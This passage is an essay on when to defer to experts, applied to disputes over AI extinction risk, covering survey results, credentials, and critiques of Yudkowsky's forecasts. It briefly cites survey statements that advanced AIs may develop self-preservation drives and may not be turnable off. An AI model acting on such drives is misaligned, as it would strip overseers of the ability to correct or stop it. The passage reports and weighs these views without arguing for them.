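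Goldman suggests that arguments can still help such a novice indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the novice may infer that the first knows more, without being able to judge the answers. The argument then serves as evidence of authority, the reverse of its role in Yudkowsky's post. Goldman lists four other sources of evidence: agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. A track record can be especially useful because a novice can sometimes check a prediction, such as the time of an eclipse, without understanding how the expert made it.

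The number of experts who hold a view is less straightforward evidence. Goldman compares some bodies of opinion to a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds no evidence because they would have agreed with whatever the guru said. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. The principle does seem too strong for followers who chose their leader carefully, since their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

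Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can't use Goldman's tests when they most need them. A well-prepared debater can outshine a real expert, and prolonged disputes often have impressive credentials on both sides. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, publicly supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Judging whether a consensus reflects independent thought or groupthink requires detailed knowledge of how the field works, because scientists routinely and legitimately rely on each other. Levy concludes that people mostly decide whom to trust by relying on sources they already trust, which works well only if those sources are good. This is as much a problem for modesty as for Yudkowsky, since "follow the experts" is little help to someone who trusts the wrong people.

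Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, agrees that credentials and track records aren't enough. He discusses how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a British advisory committee declined to recommend vaccinating children aged 12 to 15, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Watson argues that when specialists in the same field disagree like this, the public should suspend judgement rather than side with whichever body seems more humble or open. He suggests that people get to know experts in neighbouring fields who can help them decide whom to trust, as a family doctor can tell a patient a good deal about a surgeon. This is sensible advice for people who have such contacts, but suspending judgement doesn't settle what to do for a parent who must decide about a vaccine this week.

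A more radical challenge is that expert judgement may not be worth much. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites experiments in which experts making judgements under uncertainty often did no better than novices, or even chance. He adds that experts share many of the novices' biases. Physicians, like patients, respond differently when the same treatment is described in terms of gains or losses, and the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts. But a physician with the same biases as a patient may still know far more about the disease. Defenders of modesty would also ask why the reader should do any better. Evidence of expert bias is a reason to be less confident in general, but it supports the reader's own opinion only if the reader is less biased.

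### Choosing experts by their reasons

The most awkward problem for strong modesty is that choosing the right experts often requires evaluating the argument itself. Suppose someone in the early 1940s wanted to know whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any existing explosive. Explosives specialists would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To see that the physicists were the relevant experts, an outsider had to understand that the question was about atomic nuclei, not chemistry, which is already a large part of the case for the bomb.

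Defenders of modesty concede that such cases make the view harder to apply. They suggest looking for indirect signs, such as whether explosives specialists who talked to the physicists changed their minds, or which group governments chose to back, though in this case wartime secrecy would have hidden most of those signs. They also suggest using one's own judgement to work out which questions matter, then deferring to experts on the answer to each. For example, astronomers and rocket scientists could agree on the acceleration needed for space travel, but astronomers had no special knowledge of whether a rocket could produce it.

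Critics argue that the concession should go further. Suppose Geoff and Hilda seem equally reliable on whether sleeping pills work, until Geoff starts defending his view with homeopathy. Under strict modesty, a listener could discount Geoff for using homeopathic arguments about other medicines, but not about sleeping pills, because that would mean judging the disputed question directly. The distinction looks arbitrary, since bad reasoning about sleeping pills is at least as good a sign that Geoff is unreliable on them. But anyone can abuse permission to discount people for their arguments on the disputed question. An opponent of free trade could use it to dismiss every economist who supports free trade. Critics reply that this person's mistake is to reason badly about trade. That is true, but bad reasoning feels the same as good reasoning to the person doing it.

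Defenders of modesty want people to keep thinking for themselves. They distinguish a person's credence "by my lights", which reflects only that person's view of the arguments, from their credence "all things considered", which also takes into account what others think. Adam can say that the tree is an oak with probability 0.8 by his lights and 0.6 all things considered.

Keeping people's own assessments separate from the credences they reach by deferring also prevents errors when they pool their opinions. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8, Beatrice has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for him, and a third peer, Charlie, privately arrives at 0.4. If Charlie averages the three current figures, he gets 0.6. This is higher than the average of the three original assessments, 0.53, because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. In a discussion, it is therefore usually better to announce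 a credence that leaves out deference.

The distinction also answers the worry that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. A researcher can pursue an unpopular idea while admitting it is probably wrong, although few people may find it easy to do so for years. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, proposes a division of labour in which experts dissent within the narrow area they know well and defer elsewhere: "Good dissent is local dissent". A layperson who thinks they have found a flaw in expert testimony should usually suspect their own reasoning, and should consult someone with the relevant expertise before concluding that the experts are wrong.

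Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, arguing that our trust in a consensus should depend on the incentives of the people who produce it. He would defer almost completely to the short-term prices of widely traded shares, because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. Central bankers have no comparable reward for being right. Yudkowsky had thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and when the country's growth improved after the bank changed course in 2013, he took this as support for his view. He also describes how standard light boxes failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, so he filled their home with far more light than any study he could find had tried, and it seemed to help.

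Defenders of modesty reply that a fair test would count confident outsiders' failures as well as their successes. They think even the best contrarians, though right more often than chance would predict, are still wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky's examples also require less immodesty than they seem to. On Japan, he sided with economists who had already criticised the bank, so he was partly choosing between experts. The extra lights were cheap and fairly safe, so they were worth trying even for someone who thought they probably wouldn't work.

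## Experts' titles in disputes about AI risk

Yudkowsky has no degree, and some people cite this as a reason for rejecting his views on AI risk. In one discussion on LessWrong, a commenter said the people worth deferring to were those with "relevant industry experience or academic qualifications". Another thought that most scientists would want far more peer review before entertaining a claim as drastic as his. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, appealed for donations in 2025, a critic replied that his competence in deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, was in serious doubt.

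Sceptics about AI risk also cite eminent names, usually Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, LeCun asked experts who didn't believe in the extinction threat to speak up in October 2023. The "two leading researchers" in The Decoder's headline *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* are LeCun and François Chollet.

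People who are worried about AI also cite the credentials of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a video script, jai explains that the Turing Award, which both men have won, is comparable to the Nobel Prize, and then quotes their warnings. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, calls the signatories "luminaries" and Bengio "the most cited living scientist". In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky appealed to the views of "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself".

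The habit was just as common in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. In *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Zeteo promised readers warnings from "9 AI experts". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Less than two weeks later, Kohout was more sceptical in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026), under a headline that introduced her as "an AI researcher".

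### Three laureates and a signature

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks (Fortune, 2023), so a listener can't use the award to decide which of them to believe. Counting laureates doesn't help much either. Suppose each has an independent 60% chance of being right about whether AI poses a serious risk of extinction. A two-to-one split would then move a listener from 50% to 60%, no further than one laureate's opinion would. Even the 60% is a guess, because the prize was for inventing methods and not for forecasting their consequences. The listener is roughly in Arthur's position with David and Ernie, whose credentials matched, so Arthur could judge between them only by their explanations.

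A listener learns even less from a signature than from an interview. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he had been thinking of that comparison and should have focused on the word "extinction". He also quoted three critics who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. The list of names is evidence that many well-informed people considered the subject important, but it doesn't show their reasons or how likely each of them thought extinction was.

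### The principle without its name

People in these disputes seldom seem to cite the 2007 post by name, but they often use its reasoning. The LessWrong commenter who wanted more peer review was told that Yudkowsky's background "might be relevant if you knew nothing else about the situation" and if you had no opinion of his writings. In the argument about qualifications, one commenter pointed out that LeCun and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who is worried about the risk, both have impeccable credentials and can't both be right, and advised listening to what people say and trying to work out whether it is correct. Someone replied that this is much harder than reading a CV and that few people have time to do it. Both points are sound, but the advice suits listeners who have that time.

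Sceptics use the principle too. One critic of Yudkowsky's *Time* article objected that counting the experts who share a belief is a poor substitute for evidence, because experts have the same biases as everyone else.

The comments on MIRI's fundraiser contain both appeals to authority and appeals to argument. A defender said that anyone who was going to defer should look at expert opinion overall, which was fairly evenly split, and mentioned trusting Hinton. Another commenter said that the arguments had been convincing between 2005 and 2015, when most experts ignored the issue, and would still be convincing if experts were dismissive now. The defender agreed that people equipped to examine the arguments don't need a consensus. A critic objected that Hinton shares Yudkowsky's concern about extinction but had not vouched for Yudkowsky's understanding of deep learning. That objection fairly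 limits what Hinton's support can show, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's arguments.

The same defender argued that the split among experts is itself alarming. Nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, so a field whose experts do doesn't understand what it is building. This is a good reason not to feel reassured by LeCun, and also a reason to doubt anyone who, like Yudkowsky, is nearly certain of disaster.

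Expert opinion also featured in the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky published with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares in September 2025. A month later, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasted the book's title with a survey by her team at University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as the thing that most worried them about AI. The team collected the answers in June and July 2024, more than a year before the book came out, so the answers are evidence of what researchers were worried about, but not that they had considered the book's argument and rejected it.

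### Whether the experts know the arguments

An expert's dissent counts for much less if the expert probably hasn't examined the argument, as the earlier calculation with Barry illustrated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence on how often experts haven't examined the arguments about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Only 87 reached the final third of the survey.

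Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
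| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of the field they were judging. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. It is a central step in many arguments for AI risk, yet 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well. Respondents more familiar with it were less likely to think the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

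These results suggest that some experts dismiss AI risk without having weighed the main arguments for it. A listener who can't assess the arguments should give such dismissals less weight than the experts' titles would otherwise warrant. But the correlation of −0.23 is weak, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

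Another problem is that the safety researchers could account for much of the correlation. They were far less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated, and they were probably also much more familiar with instrumental convergence. Judging from the printed percentages, there were only about eight of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Knowing a term is also different from having assessed an argument. A researcher may know "instrumental convergence" well and think it is a mistake, or have considered the idea without knowing its name. 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, but only 37% knew even a little about the term for that idea. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. To be consistent, anyone who discounts sceptics for not knowing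 the safety literature would also have to discount some worried people for not knowing the engineering.

The reading passages had no clear effect. Each respondent received one of four passages at random. Three were excerpts from Russell and two other writers on technological risk, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Field interprets the small shifts as a sign that respondents' worldviews were settled. However, with about 22 people per passage, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a five-minute excerpt can't include a writer's full argument.

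### What the larger surveys add

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 language models.

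AI Impacts' *FAQ* provides a useful check on Field's result. It reports that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Ignorance of the subject therefore doesn't seem to make researchers dismiss the risk altogether. But only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so the famous 5% is mostly the opinion of people who know a great deal about AI but have given this question less attention. That makes it weak evidence of what specialists in the subject think.

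Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts answers that its invitation doesn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. It accepts that the estimates are rough, but says they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

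In the University College London survey, which is larger, with 4,260 responses in the final analysis, respondents named the one thing that most worried them about AI. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry more about something that is already happening. O’Donovan and colleagues, the London team, put their survey's response rate at 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure counts everyone who started the survey, and the lower one roughly matches the number of responses analysed.

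A headline number can also be an estimate of something other than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. Those outcomes include financial losses of more than $100 billion.

More recent results suggest growing unease. The next AI Impacts survey, carried out in 2024, was published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In the newest survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference depends on how people value the benefits of AI as well as on how likely they think disaster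 is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys give different results depending on how the questions are framed, and may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

### Forecasts without a standard argument

Experts deserve more deference on AI risk than they would if the arguments were proofs. One LessWrong writer made the comparison with Kurt Gödel, who proved that no consistent system of axioms could prove every mathematical truth. Mathematicians could settle the question by checking his proof. The arguments for AI risk are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, and each step takes judgement.

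Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, compare training an AI to evolution. They argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing of what a brain learns during its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, so they expect a much closer match between training and behaviour. A general reader can follow both sides and still not know which difference matters. Someone who has trained many models may be in a better position to judge, for the same reason that Yudkowsky gave Jaynes's fifty years of experience some weight.

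It is less clear how far experience with current systems applies to future ones. A LessWrong commenter argued that nobody has relevant experience of human-level AI, because it doesn't exist, and that someone can finish a doctorate in machine learning without thinking about its risks. Another replied that "nobody" would have to include Yudkowsky. As with the atomic bomb, the dispute is partly about which expertise is relevant.

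Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, also complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people worried about AI. They treat the book as the closest thing to such a text, but say it relies on parables, doesn't state its premises clearly and makes no testable predictions about existing systems. If they are right, argument can't easily replace authority in this dispute, because listeners can't check a case that nobody has set out in full.

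The replies beneath the essay mostly addressed its demand for evidence. One commenter said the dangerous behaviour might not appear until AI systems were very capable, so people would have to reason about it in advance. Another said an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a human who became superintelligent could be a disaster too. Both points are reasonable, but neither supplies the missing standard argument.

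Readers can assess the arguments one at a time. One published list separates ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, with objections to each and the names of well-known people who have discussed it favourably. A reader who rejects one of them, such as the evolution analogy, would still have to consider the others. This variety also makes endorsements harder to interpret, because two eminent people who say they are worried may accept different arguments and reject each other's. Sceptics also give different reasons. Some of Field's respondents thought that current methods would never produce human-level AI, while others thought that corporate misuse was the more pressing problem.

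### Yudkowsky's record

People who can't assess the arguments may want to defer to Yudkowsky, who has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues that they should first look at Yudkowsky's record of forecasts. Garfinkel doesn't hold Yudkowsky's lack of a degree against him, and thinks some people make too much of it. He also acknowledges that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has published his reasoning at length. But he argues that anyone who defers anyway is relying on Yudkowsky's judgement, and that past forecasts are evidence about it.

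Two of the forecasts had clearly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. A third example comes from his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, where he imagined a few programmers in a basement having a crucial insight and writing an AI that rapidly improved itself. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge, and progress since then has depended heavily on computing power and data.

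Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked these examples because they were unflattering, and that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better. He also notes that Hanson praised a project that now looks like a dead end. After a long discussion, he said he would soften parts of the essay. He would clarify that he thought the early arguments for sudden AI progress had too many gaps to justify great confidence, whether or not the conclusion was true. He would also qualify or drop a criticism of Yudkowsky's more mathematical arguments, after commenters suggested a more favourable reading.

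The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. People who make few bold claims have few visible failures, and Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's early recognition of the problem mattered more than his misses. He accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident, and advised correcting for that and then giving substantial weight to his general picture of the problem, without adopting his exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable credences, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

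Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave an example of why the numbers matter. Work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction is worthwhile only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 99.99%, that work has a ten-thousandth of the value it would otherwise have, and if the chance is 50%, it has half. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's figure outright. A funder who gave 30% weight to the 99.99% estimate and 70% to a colleague's estimate of 10% would put humanity's chance of surviving AI at 63%, compared with 90% on the colleague's view alone. The pandemic work would then be worth about 30% less than on the colleague's view. Partial deference offers much less protection against extreme claims of benefit. If Yudkowsky thought one project was a thousand times more useful than another, and the colleague thought they were equally useful, the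 same weights would still make the first project about 300 times more useful.
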